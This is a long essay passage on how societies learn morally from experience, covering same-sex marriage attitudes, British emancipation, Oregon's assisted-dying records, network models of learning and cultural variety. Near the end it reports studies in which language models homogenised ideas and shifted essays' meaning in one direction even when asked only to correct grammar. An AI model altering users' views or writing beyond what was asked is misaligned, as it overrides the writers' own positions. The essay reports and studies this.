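The psychologists Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues studied whether changes in the law influence attitudes toward gay people. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) describes how they used about a million responses collected over twelve years by the website Project Implicit. The site asks visitors about their attitudes and times how quickly they sort words and pictures, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the paired ideas, such as "gay" and "bad". The researchers grouped respondents by state and compared the trend in bias before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage. Bias had been stable or falling beforehand,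 and afterwards it fell about twice as fast.

In the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias against gay people rose just after the Supreme Court imposed it in June 2015. People in those states had been able to watch same-sex marriage in Massachusetts for eleven years, and nothing had suddenly gone wrong there. The rise is easier to explain as resentment of an outside decision than as a response to results. It also suggests that bias fell faster in other states partly because people took a local law as a sign of what their neighbours thought.

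The study can't fully separate the effect of a law from the effect of the opinion that produced it. States tend to legalise same-sex marriage when attitudes are already improving, and Hehman accepts that laws and attitudes may influence each other. The website's visitors are also volunteers, who may not react as their neighbours do. Psychology in Action's *Same-Sex Marriage in the United States* points out that RAND's team found no backlash. But RAND measured attitudes to same-sex marriage, while Ofosu and colleagues measured attitudes to gay people, so some Americans may have accepted same-sex marriage while coming to like gay people less.

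Fuerstein favours contact as the explanation. He cites research showing that people feel more empathy for a group after good experiences with its members, and that friendships between groups reduce hostility. He adds that the contact has to be open, because a man who works beside a lesbian for years without knowing it learns nothing about lesbians. Same-sex marriage makes open contact more common, because people notice a wedding photograph on a colleague's desk or a couple with a child at the local school. The explanation is plausible, but Fuerstein infers it from research on other groups and does not measure how many people changed their view of same-sex marriage after meeting a married same-sex couple.

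Recent surveys count against any simple version of these explanations. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed 2.5 million more Project Implicit responses from 2021 to 2024. Anti-gay bias rose by about a tenth, although earlier trends had pointed to a further fall. Conservatives' openly reported preference for straight people grew by 35 per cent, while liberals' fell slightly. Bias also rose faster among people under 20 than among those over 40, though the younger group remained much less biased. Teenagers today presumably know more openly gay people than their grandparents did at their age, so contact has not been enough to protect the earlier gains.

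Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen. Gallup found it at 65 per cent in May 2026, six points below its peak. Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent. Support fell six points among independents, to 67 per cent, and stayed at 87 per cent among Democrats. The predicted harms had still not appeared, and the RAND review, the fullest account so far of the evidence against them, came out in the middle of the decline. Some Republicans who supported same-sex marriage may have left the party, which would exaggerate the fall within it. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that hostile political rhetoric and the general upheaval since 2020 were the cause, but they can't show it.

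Observed results therefore seem to have played a limited part. They made one argument against same-sex marriage much harder to defend honestly, and people who objected only because of the risk to other families had good reason to stop objecting. Yet new campaigns are repeating the old predictions, according to *The results are in, and same-sex marriage was a win for children*, written for Why Marriage Matters by a researcher on the RAND review. Much of the wider change in attitudes probably came from contact and from the example of local law. Contact can be moral learning if it leads people to correct what they had misjudged, but following the law is not moral learning even when the law is right, because people who defer to a good law would often have deferred to a bad one.

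### Emancipation and the price of sugar

British politicians treated the end of colonial slavery as an experiment from the start, and the historian Seymour Drescher took the title of *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) from their language. Parliament passed the abolition law in 1833, and most enslaved people in Britain's Caribbean colonies became fully free in 1838, after several years of compulsory "apprenticeship" to their former owners. Planters had predicted that freed people would work only as much as they needed to survive, while many abolitionists, following Adam Smith, had predicted that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves.

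In Fuerstein's summary, Anderson found that the planters were wrong, and also that prosperity came to depend less on the kind of field labour slaves had done as industry grew. Drescher gives a less cheerful account, in which Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariffs that protected colonial sugar, and the planters struggled to compete with Cuba and Brazil, where slaves still grew sugar. By mid-century many people in Britain considered the experiment an economic failure.

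Anderson and Drescher disagree less than it seems, because freed people could work hard without producing sugar. Many left the estates to farm for themselves where they could find land. On crowded Barbados, where little land was available, sugar production held up. Falling exports hurt planters and reduced the colonies' revenue, but they are poor evidence that freed people were lazy, and they don't show what freed people gained from working for themselves. The abolitionists who promised cheaper sugar were still wrong, at least about places with land to spare.

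Anderson thinks the experiment weakened the belief that black people were naturally lazy, but it strengthened that belief in some Britons. The essayist Thomas Carlyle took the troubles of the sugar colonies as proof of it, and defenders of slavery in the American South cited those troubles as a warning. Few of these people would ever meet a Jamaican smallholder, so contact could not correct the prejudices with which they interpreted the trade figures.

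Yet Britain did not bring slavery back. If the moral case had depended on cheap sugar, the disappointing years should have weakened it, but they seem to have had very little effect. One explanation is that most Britons had made up their minds before 1833, so the experiment tested only the cost of acting on that judgment. But Dewey's standard for a value judgment is whether people still endorse it when they know what it involves. A costly success is better evidence by that standard than a profitable one, because it shows that people did not approve of the change merely because it made money.

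The British public, however, was not an ideal judge. Taxpayers had paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, but after 1846 shoppers could buy cheap sugar grown by slaves in Cuba, so they did not bear the full cost of opposing slavery. The best judges were the former slaves, who had lived under both systems. Those who could leave the plantations generally did, which is stronger evidence about slavery than the trade figures.

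Emancipation settled whether a slave colony could free its workers without collapsing, and it showed that free labour was not always cheaper. The results could not show whether slavery would still have been wrong if it had made everyone else rich, but by then most British people no longer considered that an open question.

### Oregon's records

Oregon's voters approved assisted dying in 1994. Since 1997, the law has let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to adults they expect to die within six months, and the patients must take the drugs themselves. The state publishes figures every year, which other governments have studied closely. A committee of the House of Lords took evidence in Oregon before it reported on a similar British bill in 2005. In *Carter v. Canada* (2012), a judge in British Columbia reviewed the experience of Oregon and several European countries and concluded that careful safeguards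 could greatly reduce the risk to vulnerable people. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that decision in 2015. The Irish High Court considered much of the same evidence in *Fleming v. Ireland* (2013) and reached the opposite conclusion.

Most of the patients in the records have been white, insured and already in hospice care, so the law has not mainly ended the lives of poor people who could not get proper care, as some feared early on. But the reports depend largely on what the prescribing doctors tell the state. Fuerstein expects people who suffer under a bad law to complain and organise, but a patient whose relatives pressed her into asking for the drugs cannot do so once she has died. A low number of reported abuses could therefore mean either that abuse is rare or that it is well hidden.

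Many patients also tell their doctors they fear being a burden on their families. Supporters of the law regard this as a reason a dying person is entitled to act on, while opponents regard it as an adaptive preference, which people form because others have made them feel like a burden. Better records could show how often patients mention this fear, and interviews might reveal how freely they chose. Legislators would still have to decide how much risk of a wrongful death to accept to spare other people a death they dread.

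## Does this learning need slow or local diffusion?

Children born to the first same-sex couples who married in Massachusetts were about 11 when the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in every state. The comparison between states therefore ended before anyone could see how those children fared as adults. Communities can learn less from a new practice when it spreads faster than its effects appear.

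### Adopting before the results arrive

Suppose one of 50 communities adopts a practice whose important effects take 15 years to show. Other communities copy it, and the number of adopters doubles at regular intervals until all 50 have it.

| Adopters double every | Adopters when the first results arrive | Year in which the last community adopts | Communities with visible results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
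| 6 years | about 6 | 34 | about 9 |
| 3 years | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 years | all 50 | 11 | none |

If adopters double every six years, 44 communities can still look at the pioneer's experience before they decide, but only 18 can if adopters double every three years. If they double every two years, no comparison group remains after about 11 years, and everyone must wait another four years to learn the effects of what they have all adopted.

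How well placed communities are depends on the ratio of the feedback delay to the doubling time. A practice whose effects appeared within 15 months could double every six months and leave communities as well placed as in the slowest case in the table. But some delays can't shrink. American states adopt laws faster than they did in the 1950s, though it still takes about 18 years to see how a law affects a whole childhood.

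In practice, adoption usually slows before it reaches everyone, because the last communities are the most reluctant. A few holdouts may therefore remain even after a fast start, and everyone else can use them as a comparison group. The comparison is imperfect, since whatever made them reluctant may also affect how they fare.

Communities that decide before the results arrive can still see how many others have adopted the practice, and they may mistake this for evidence that it works. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explains the mistake in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles,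 which already cancels out your draw, and the other two answers make red a little more likely. So you say red. Everyone after you reasons the same way, and the group can settle on red even if most of the marbles drawn are blue.

Nobody in this group is foolish, but after the first few announcements, people no longer reveal anything about their own marbles. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the theory predicts, although some people ignore the others and announce what they drew, which helps those who come after them. A town may be in a similar position if ten others have adopted a practice and none has results yet. It may count ten judgments in favour when eight of those towns only copied the other two.

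### Giving up a good practice too soon

Communities can also make the opposite mistake and reject a better practice. Suppose a familiar practice succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A group tries the new practice ten times and will drop it if it succeeds four times or fewer. The group has about a 17 per cent chance of dropping the better practice through bad luck. If everybody hears about the trial and acts on the result, nobody tries the new practice again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake.

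If five groups each run ten trials without hearing from one another, they will all drop the better practice only about once in 8,000 cases, because all five would have to be unlucky. As long as one group keeps it, the others can rediscover it later.

But the groups can't stay apart for ever. Each has a 17 per cent chance of returning to the worse practice, so in about 60 per cent of cases at least one of the five will do so. If they pooled all 50 trials before judging, they would choose wrongly only about 6 per cent of the time. Isolation also lets bad practices survive. If the new practice succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, at least one of the five isolated groups would keep it after its ten trials in about 90 per cent of cases.

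It is therefore better to combine the two approaches, which is the idea behind transient diversity. Groups start separately, those with encouraging results carry on, and all of them share their results once there is much more evidence. With 200 trials of the better practice, the same rule would go wrong in well under 1 per cent of cases.

### Zollman's model

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with a model that two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, had devised. It concerns researchers who are choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse:

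1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about how likely it is that the new treatment is better.
2. Each uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better.
3. Those who use the new treatment see how well it does, which varies by chance. Using the old treatment gives no information about the new one.
4. Each researcher revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She counts her own results and those of the researchers she is in contact with.
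5. They repeat this until they have all gone back to the old treatment, or are all more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two most hopeful try it. The treatment is better, but each trial has a 40 per cent chance of going slightly badly, and both do. If the treatment were worse, that chance would be 60 per cent, so each bad result multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Once the researchers share both results, even the most hopeful lowers her estimate from 0.66 to 0.46, and they all abandon the better treatment permanently. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most hopeful researcher had known only about her own trial, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have tried again and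 might have discovered the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements, 10,000 times each. In a ring, each researcher hears only from the two beside her. In a wheel, a researcher at the centre also exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everybody hears from everybody. Groups in a ring were the most likely to settle on the better treatment and those in a complete network the least likely, but the complete network reached the right answer much faster. When Zollman tested every possible network of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections generally did better, but the gain was modest and came with slower learning. With six researchers, the chance of success ranged from a little over 80 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, while the average time to reach it varied more than threefold.

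Medicine may supply a real case. In 1954 an American doctor called Palmer published a study of stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. He had found no bacteria living in them. On the usual account, most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible decades later. Palmer had used a stain that does not show it well. If fewer people had read his careful study, somebody might have caught the mistake sooner.

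In Zollman's model, researchers always find out eventually if the old treatment is better, because anyone who uses the new one keeps getting results and in time gives it up. Limited communication therefore protects them only against rejecting a good new treatment. Societies often face the opposite danger, because they may adopt a harmful practice, wait 15 years for results, and by then find it hard to stop.

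### Only on hard problems

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of limited communication usually disappeared. Zollman had compared an option that succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one that succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time, a difference so small that even a batch of 1,000 trials makes the better option look worse about 46 per cent of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's success rate to 51 per cent, ten researchers in a ring did less than 2 percentage points better than ten who shared everything. At 52.5 per cent and above, there was no difference. Even at 52.5 per cent, a batch of 1,000 trials is misleading only about one time in twenty, so researchers who share their results rarely all settle on the worse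 option.

In a larger group of 100 researchers, with the original tiny difference between options, the ring succeeded every time and the complete network succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If each round lasted a year, a society using the ring would wait nearly two thousand years to avoid an error that happens less than once in a hundred attempts.

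Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when researchers are few, their batches of evidence are small, and the options are hard to tell apart. Societies seem to meet the first two conditions. There are 50 American states and about 200 countries, and each may get one noisy result about a law in a decade. The third condition holds for some questions but not others. Two ways of financing health care may have nearly equal effects, but slavery and freedom did not, and small samples were not the reason people misjudged them.

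Sharing less evidence would still be an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that people could instead keep investigating options that look unpromising, or agree on how much evidence they need before dropping one. They also examine an earlier model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes deliberately use the option they think is worse. Eight researchers who do this 5 per cent of the time do better in a ring, but at 35 per cent they do better if everyone is in contact. So a community that tests alternatives often enough need not limit what its members share. These differences, too, shrink when the better option is easy to recognise.

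Rosenstock and colleagues stress that nobody knows which real communities resemble which of these models. But their results make it hard to defend slow communication as a general policy for societies, because it has broad drawbacks and helps only in a narrow range of cases.

### Experiments with people

Many experiments ask people to search through a large number of possible solutions. Similar solutions usually have similar scores, so the search is like climbing hills in fog. On smooth ground with a single hill, anyone who keeps going up will reach the top. On rugged ground, a climber may reach the top of a small hill without knowing that a higher one exists. If everyone has followed the first person to find a small hill, nobody is left to look for a higher one.

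David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search. In the long run, simulated people who could see only their neighbours' solutions did better than those who could see everybody's. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested real people in eight networks and found instead that groups did better when information spread quickly. Zollman's review lists this experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but that was not the experiment's main result.

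*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. In its simulations of ten networks, either result could occur, depending on how people copied. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* explains that well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, and poorly connected groups do better when members copy the most successful one. This makes sense, because copying the current leader can quickly bring everyone to the same mediocre solution. People who follow the majority are already cautious, since several people must adopt a new solution before the rest will.

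*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports an experiment that supports partial isolation. Groups of six people tried to develop a virtual remedy for a virus by building on earlier discoveries. In some groups, all six worked together throughout, while in others they worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice (*Collective minds*). Nobody in the fully connected groups reached the most complex innovations, but 58 per cent of people in the partially connected groups did (ASU News, *The pitfalls of knowing more*, 2016).

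The exchanges were probably as important as the separation. Pairs working alone could follow different lines of discovery, and a newcomer could then bring in what another pair had found. Three pairs that never met could have made different discoveries but would have had no way to combine them. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) later reported a simulation in which culture accumulated most when a population was moderately fragmented.

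Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested a more realistic task by running 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems. They varied how efficiently information could travel between participants, who switched only to solutions that scored higher than their own. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This agrees with Barkoczi and Galesic's account, since the participants were copying success.

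However, sparse contact does not encourage every kind of variety. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave networks of 16 people a complex problem and separated the search for information from the search for explanations. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also connected to each other, people gathered more varied information but produced less varied theories. Similarly, a group of neighbouring towns might collect many different facts about a new law but all explain them in the same way.

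Timing may matter as much as who talks to whom. Northeastern University's *Collective cognition* describes a study of people who influence one another as they solve problems. Constant influence usually raises the average quality of their solutions but lowers the quality of the best one, because people explore less. Intermittent influence kept the benefits of constant influence. *Copy or collaborate?* reaches a related conclusion with a simulation of ten rounds. If members spent at least one round working out new solutions together before they began to copy, the fully connected group did better than a group arranged in a line, both on average and in its best solution.

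These experiments show that early copying can narrow a search, and that people can avoid this without cutting off contact permanently. They are much weaker evidence about how whole societies learn. The participants were mostly strangers in small groups, and they could see at once how well a solution scored. No experiment of this kind has a feedback delay of 15 years, so none tests what happens when people copy a practice before anyone can tell how well it works.

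### When the best answer changes

So far we have assumed that the better option stays better. Transient diversity is enough in that case, because people can safely agree once they have found the right answer. But a custom that worked in a farming village may fail in a city. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024) ask what happens if the right answer can change after everyone has agreed on it.

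In their model, people choose between two actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the other. Occasional shocks make either action equally likely to be the better one. People can't tell from their own results how well the other action would now do. They choose whichever action seems best at the moment, but very rarely someone takes the other by mistake. Strong links let people see everything their contacts do and how it turns out. Weak links pass on information only occasionally, between people who are taking different actions, and then pass on nothing for a while.

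If all links are strong, connected people soon all do the same thing. They are right at first, but after a shock they carry on as before, because nobody is doing anything else they could learn from. In the long run they are right about half the time. Mistakes help a little, since a person who takes the other action by accident may discover that it is now better. If shocks occur at rate λ and mistakes at rate ε, the share of people taking the better action is at most ½ + ε/(2(λ + ε)). With a shock every ten years and a mistake every hundred, the limit is about 55 per cent.

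Weakening the links does not solve the problem by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two people joined by a strong link with two joined by a weak one. The weakly linked pair does worse, because they get their news later and no additional people are trying something different. Weak links help when they connect groups that would otherwise have no contact, because those groups can keep acting differently and still occasionally learn how the others are doing.

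The best arrangement is a large core whose members quickly learn each other's results, with weak links to many very small communities outside it. When a shock makes the core's action the worse one, some of the small communities are probably already taking the better one. Once the core hears from one of them, all its members can switch. Suppose the core contains 950 of 1,000 people and is almost always right, while the 50 outsiders are right only half the time. Then about 97 per cent of the population is right at any moment.

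For this to work, the core must hear from some outside community much more often than the world changes, but be in contact with each particular community only rarely. Contact reduces variety, because whenever the core and a small community compare results, the one with the worse action adopts the other's, and they become alike. If the core were in constant touch with all the small communities, they would soon all act as it does.

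Acemoglu and colleagues also consider people who want to act like their neighbours. If this desire is strong enough, nobody switches, even when they know the other action is better. For example, someone with ten neighbours will not switch alone if matching each of them is worth more than a tenth of the difference in value between the two actions. When the desire is moderate, two halves of a connected network can keep to different actions indefinitely. This preserves variety, but the half with the worse action does not benefit from it.

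In the worked example, the 50 outsiders do far worse than the 950 people who benefit from watching them, which the average does not show. This may be acceptable if the outsiders are a religious community who prefer their own way of life and can leave it. It would be much harder to justify if the core had chosen some poor and remote villages to be its outsiders. The kibbutzim were close to the voluntary case, except that members had to give up a great deal to leave.

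### What does the work?

Slowness, locality and variety often occur together, but they do different things.

Slow adoption can keep a practice from spreading to everyone before its results appear, but slow news has no such benefit. In the case where adopters double every three years, the first results arrive in year 15, when 18 communities have still not adopted the practice. If news of the results took another five years to spread, it would arrive in year 20, three years after the last community had made its choice. Suppose instead that everyone hears the results as soon as they appear, but ten communities agree not to adopt the practice until year 15. Their agreement preserves a comparison between adopters and non-adopters without keeping anyone uninformed.

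Locality helps if it allows places to differ. Ten isolated villages that inherited the same custom can learn nothing about the alternatives from one another. Communities can also differ without being far apart. Two religious groups in the same city may bring up children in very different ways and see each other's results every day. But being close doesn't guarantee learning, since American legislators who follow their own party may take little interest in a law whose effects are visible just across the border.

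All the successful arrangements preserve variety, which disappears when everybody copies the current leader. Zollman's ring preserves it by limiting what people hear, and Kummerfeld and Zollman's more adventurous researchers do so by continuing to test options they doubt. Derex and Boyd's pairs stayed different because they worked apart between exchanges. Slow or local diffusion is therefore one way to preserve variety, but it is often wasteful.

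Variety is not enough, though, as the two stubborn halves of Acemoglu and colleagues' network show. People also have to compare results and be willing to change. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out that the mechanisms keeping scientists' approaches diverse can also stop scientists from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. Similarly, communities that distrust each other may learn almost nothing from one another, even in a region with plenty of variety.

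How long the variety should last depends on how long a practice takes to show its effects and how confident people already are about it. Suppose 5 of the 50 communities try a practice for 15 years while the other 45 wait. If the practice turns out to be harmful, waiting has spared those 45 communities 15 bad years each, or 675 community-years. If it turns out to be good, they have gone without its benefits for the same 675 community-years. When the two outcomes are equally likely and equally serious, the expected harm avoided equals the expected benefit missed, and it is better to wait because the comparison will make the eventual decision more reliable. When people already have strong reasons to think the practice is good, waiting becomes much harder to defend.

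### Moral questions have no agreed score

In these models and experiments, every option has a score, and people agree that a higher score is better. This simplification is reasonable for parts of many moral disputes. Parents on a kibbutz who disagreed about communal sleeping could all accept that a child sleeping badly counted against it. If a disagreement is about consequences everyone cares about, the feedback arithmetic and the risk of giving up too soon both apply directly.

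Zollman's results apply less well when people disagree about what to count, because the researchers in his model could always agree on what a bad result was. Even if every legislature received Oregon's records on assisted dying the day the state compiled them, they would still disagree about how to score a patient's fear of being a burden.

Adaptation causes a different problem. Suppose a practice succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, but people who live with it come to regard half of its failures as normal. They will report success 70 per cent of the time and sincerely recommend the practice over one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. More trials would not correct this error, because everyone who tries the practice adapts in the same way, and pooling their reports would only make people more certain of the wrong conclusion.

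The models leave out this reason for communities to preserve variety. A community that has not adopted the practice provides a comparison and includes people who have not got used to the practice's failures. People who have moved between the two communities come closest to Mill's competent judges, so contact through migrants is more useful for moral learning than a weak link that carries only a score.

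The models also treat eventual agreement on one option as success. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume everyone has the same preferences, and suggest that different preferences would create more variety. But two communities can compare their experience of communal meals and still differ over whether they enjoy them, without either having failed to learn. Transient diversity suits questions that have the same answer for everybody, such as whether a punishment is cruel, but as Mill argued, variety in matters of taste and temperament need never end.

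When a question has one right answer, continuing to try the alternatives can itself be morally wrong. In a simulation, a researcher who uses an inferior treatment for a few more rounds loses only a few points. But if Britain had kept slavery in one colony as a comparison group, thousands of people would have remained enslaved so that others could be surer of what they already had good reason to believe.

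## Is there still enough variety among societies, and does AI reduce it?

Communities can compare their results only if they still live differently. Mill worried that the English were becoming too alike. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most of the world has now become too alike, and that our civilisation may eventually fall because of it.

### Hanson's cultural drift

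Hanson calls the problem cultural drift, meaning that a culture's norms keep changing and little stops them from getting worse. He explains it at length in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan.

Hanson's argument depends on a difference between practices that individuals can vary and practices that everyone must share. An employee can try a new way of taking notes, and colleagues can copy it if it works. But if the company makes every department document its work the same way, nobody can try an alternative. Such a rule improves mainly when companies with different rules compete and the better-run ones grow. Hanson thinks many laws and moral norms are like this. In his essay *Pay Pariah Cults?*, he notes that Iran is the only country that lets people sell their organs. Someone elsewhere who thinks this is a good idea can't try it, so the norm can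 improve only through selection among whole cultures.

In Hanson's account, this selection works well when there are many cultures, badly adapted ones fail, circumstances change slowly, and cultures rarely change at random. He thinks all of this was true in 1700. The world then had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people in and around a village. The villagers lived close to starvation, so a village that took up a harmful custom might soon be absorbed by its neighbours. Each generation tried to live as its parents had, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double.

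Since then, governments have merged the villages, often by force, into one or two hundred nations whose elites now share a single culture. Wealth, peace and medicine now let badly adapted cultures survive. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change their culture for reasons that have little to do with its survival.

The more independent cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be ready when circumstances change. Suppose each culture has a 1 per cent chance of already having customs that suit the new circumstances. Among 100,000 independent cultures, about 1,000 will be ready. Among 200, there is a 13 per cent chance that none will be. With a single worldwide culture, that chance is 99 per cent.

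Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is falling birth rates. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop, and he thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries.

### Survival and moral improvement

Hanson judges a culture's norms by whether they help it survive and grow, not by whether they are good. In *Pay Pariah Cults?* he suggests paying people to found lasting cultures that disagree with the dominant one, even about slavery, democracy and gender equality. By his standard, a slave society that outgrew its free neighbours would be a success. He would answer that people who care about freedom must find a way of life that preserves it, or it will vanish along with them. That is true, and it makes survival necessary for lasting moral progress, but we can't use survival to tell which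 changes are progress.

The essay *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related objection. If the Amish replace us, selection has done what Hanson wants, so it is unclear why this would be a loss for humanity rather than just for our own culture. A reply, evidently by Hanson, accepts that the loss is mainly one for people who value the present culture, just as Romans who liked theirs had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. It adds that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably do damage everywhere.

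Hanson also overstates the role of selection. In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) attribute cultural change to selection, adaptation of inherited culture, and borrowing between societies. A society that can adapt and borrow may drop a bad practice before the practice destroys it. Britain abolished slavery, and the kibbutzim gave up communal sleeping, without another culture displacing them. If the Amish multiply for two centuries, some of their descendants will probably leave or become more liberal, as the comments on the essay point out.

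But a society can borrow a practice only if somebody else has kept it or tried it. So even if Hanson is wrong that cultures must die for norms to improve, he could still be right to worry about the loss of variety.

### Are the world's values converging?

Hanson's evidence for a single elite culture is largely his impression that the ambitious people he meets are keen to show they would fit into any international organisation. The evidence about the general public is much better. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They used the 40 questions about values that were included in all seven rounds of the survey between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and used the standard deviation of those averages to measure how much countries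 differed.

The country averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When their countries were first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

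Jackson and Medvedev found the same trend among the 18 countries that had taken part in the survey at least five times, which suggests that the divergence was not just a result of the survey adding many countries over the years. They also followed 33 countries through three decades. Values differed more among these countries in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no more in the 2010s.

Countries may be diverging because they are moving in the same direction at different speeds. A review called *Cultures and Persons* reports that values favouring individual freedom over obedience rose in almost every country studied, but rose fastest in knowledge-based economies. If the slower countries eventually catch up, the present variety may be temporary. But at least some countries do not seem to be moving in the same direction. On the seven questions with the greatest divergence, Jackson and Medvedev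 found that average views in Asia and Africa had stayed about the same, and on obedience Pakistan moved the opposite way from Australia.

Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have become more alike. The correlation between being close on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. This matters because a standard deviation can rise while the number of distinct positions falls. Suppose four countries have average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the second moves to 0.2 and the third to 0.8, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.30, but only two positions remain. Two blocs are enough to test a practice that people either adopt or don't, but they would get through a longer list of options much more slowly than four separate countries.

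Convergence within regions also removes the most useful comparisons. Neighbours tend to share a climate, a history and a level of wealth, so when they differ in one custom, we can more easily see what the custom does. Australia and Pakistan differ in so many ways that we can learn little about obedience by comparing their results.

The survey shows that most people do not belong to a single world culture, at least in their views about sex, family and authority, so there is still plenty to compare on those subjects. But it measures opinions rather than laws, and it does not directly test Hanson's claim about elites. His complaint is fair on subjects where nearly every government has the same law, such as the sale of organs.

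### What AI does to ideas and writing

The survey data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show the effect of large language models, the AI systems that now help people write and think. Most research on that effect has used small creative tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a task in which people invented toys. Only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were distinct, compared with 100 per cent of the ideas people produced alone. This was the most extreme result in a set of tasks.

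A newer experiment shows that AI's effect on variety depends on what people ask it to do. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some invented their own metaphor and had the AI polish only the explanation. The researchers scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average of the others. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.40 against 0.42 for native speakers. When the AI supplied ideas, metaphors in both groups became more alike, at about 0.45 and 0.46, with no detectable difference between the groups. When the AI only polished explanations, the metaphors stayed almost as varied as without AI, but the explanations became more similar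 in style.

Independent judges gave writers higher ratings for creativity when an AI had given them ideas. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the group's ideas less varied. The American states face a similar problem when each would rather watch another state try a policy than try it itself.

Political writing shows the same narrowing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version based on each person's stated view, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident or educated they appeared. Yet their opinions seemed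 more extreme, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

The writers could have prevented much of this, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. In a follow-up study, warning people about the distortions did not change how often they edited the AI's text or how often they preferred it.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among those who used it heavily. This seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' result, but the heavy users chose how much to use the AI, and people with no firm opinion may be more willing to let a machine write the essay. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the AI always received some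 statement of what the writer thought, so it had a position to make more emphatic.

Both teams found that different companies' models have similar effects. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted a little and in many directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and in the same direction, even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar. They also cite research in which AI help made writing from other cultures more Western in style. That research bears more directly on whether societies are becoming alike than a comparison of writers within one country does.

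*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by an AI with text written entirely by people. These older studies are therefore weak evidence about people who use an AI for help. The three experiments above avoid this problem.

### Does AI make opinions more alike?

People can write similar essays and still think differently, so AI's effect on opinions needs separate evidence. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44 per cent of participants who discussed American political issues with a language model said the conversation had changed their views. The six models tested had very similar effects on participants' opinions.

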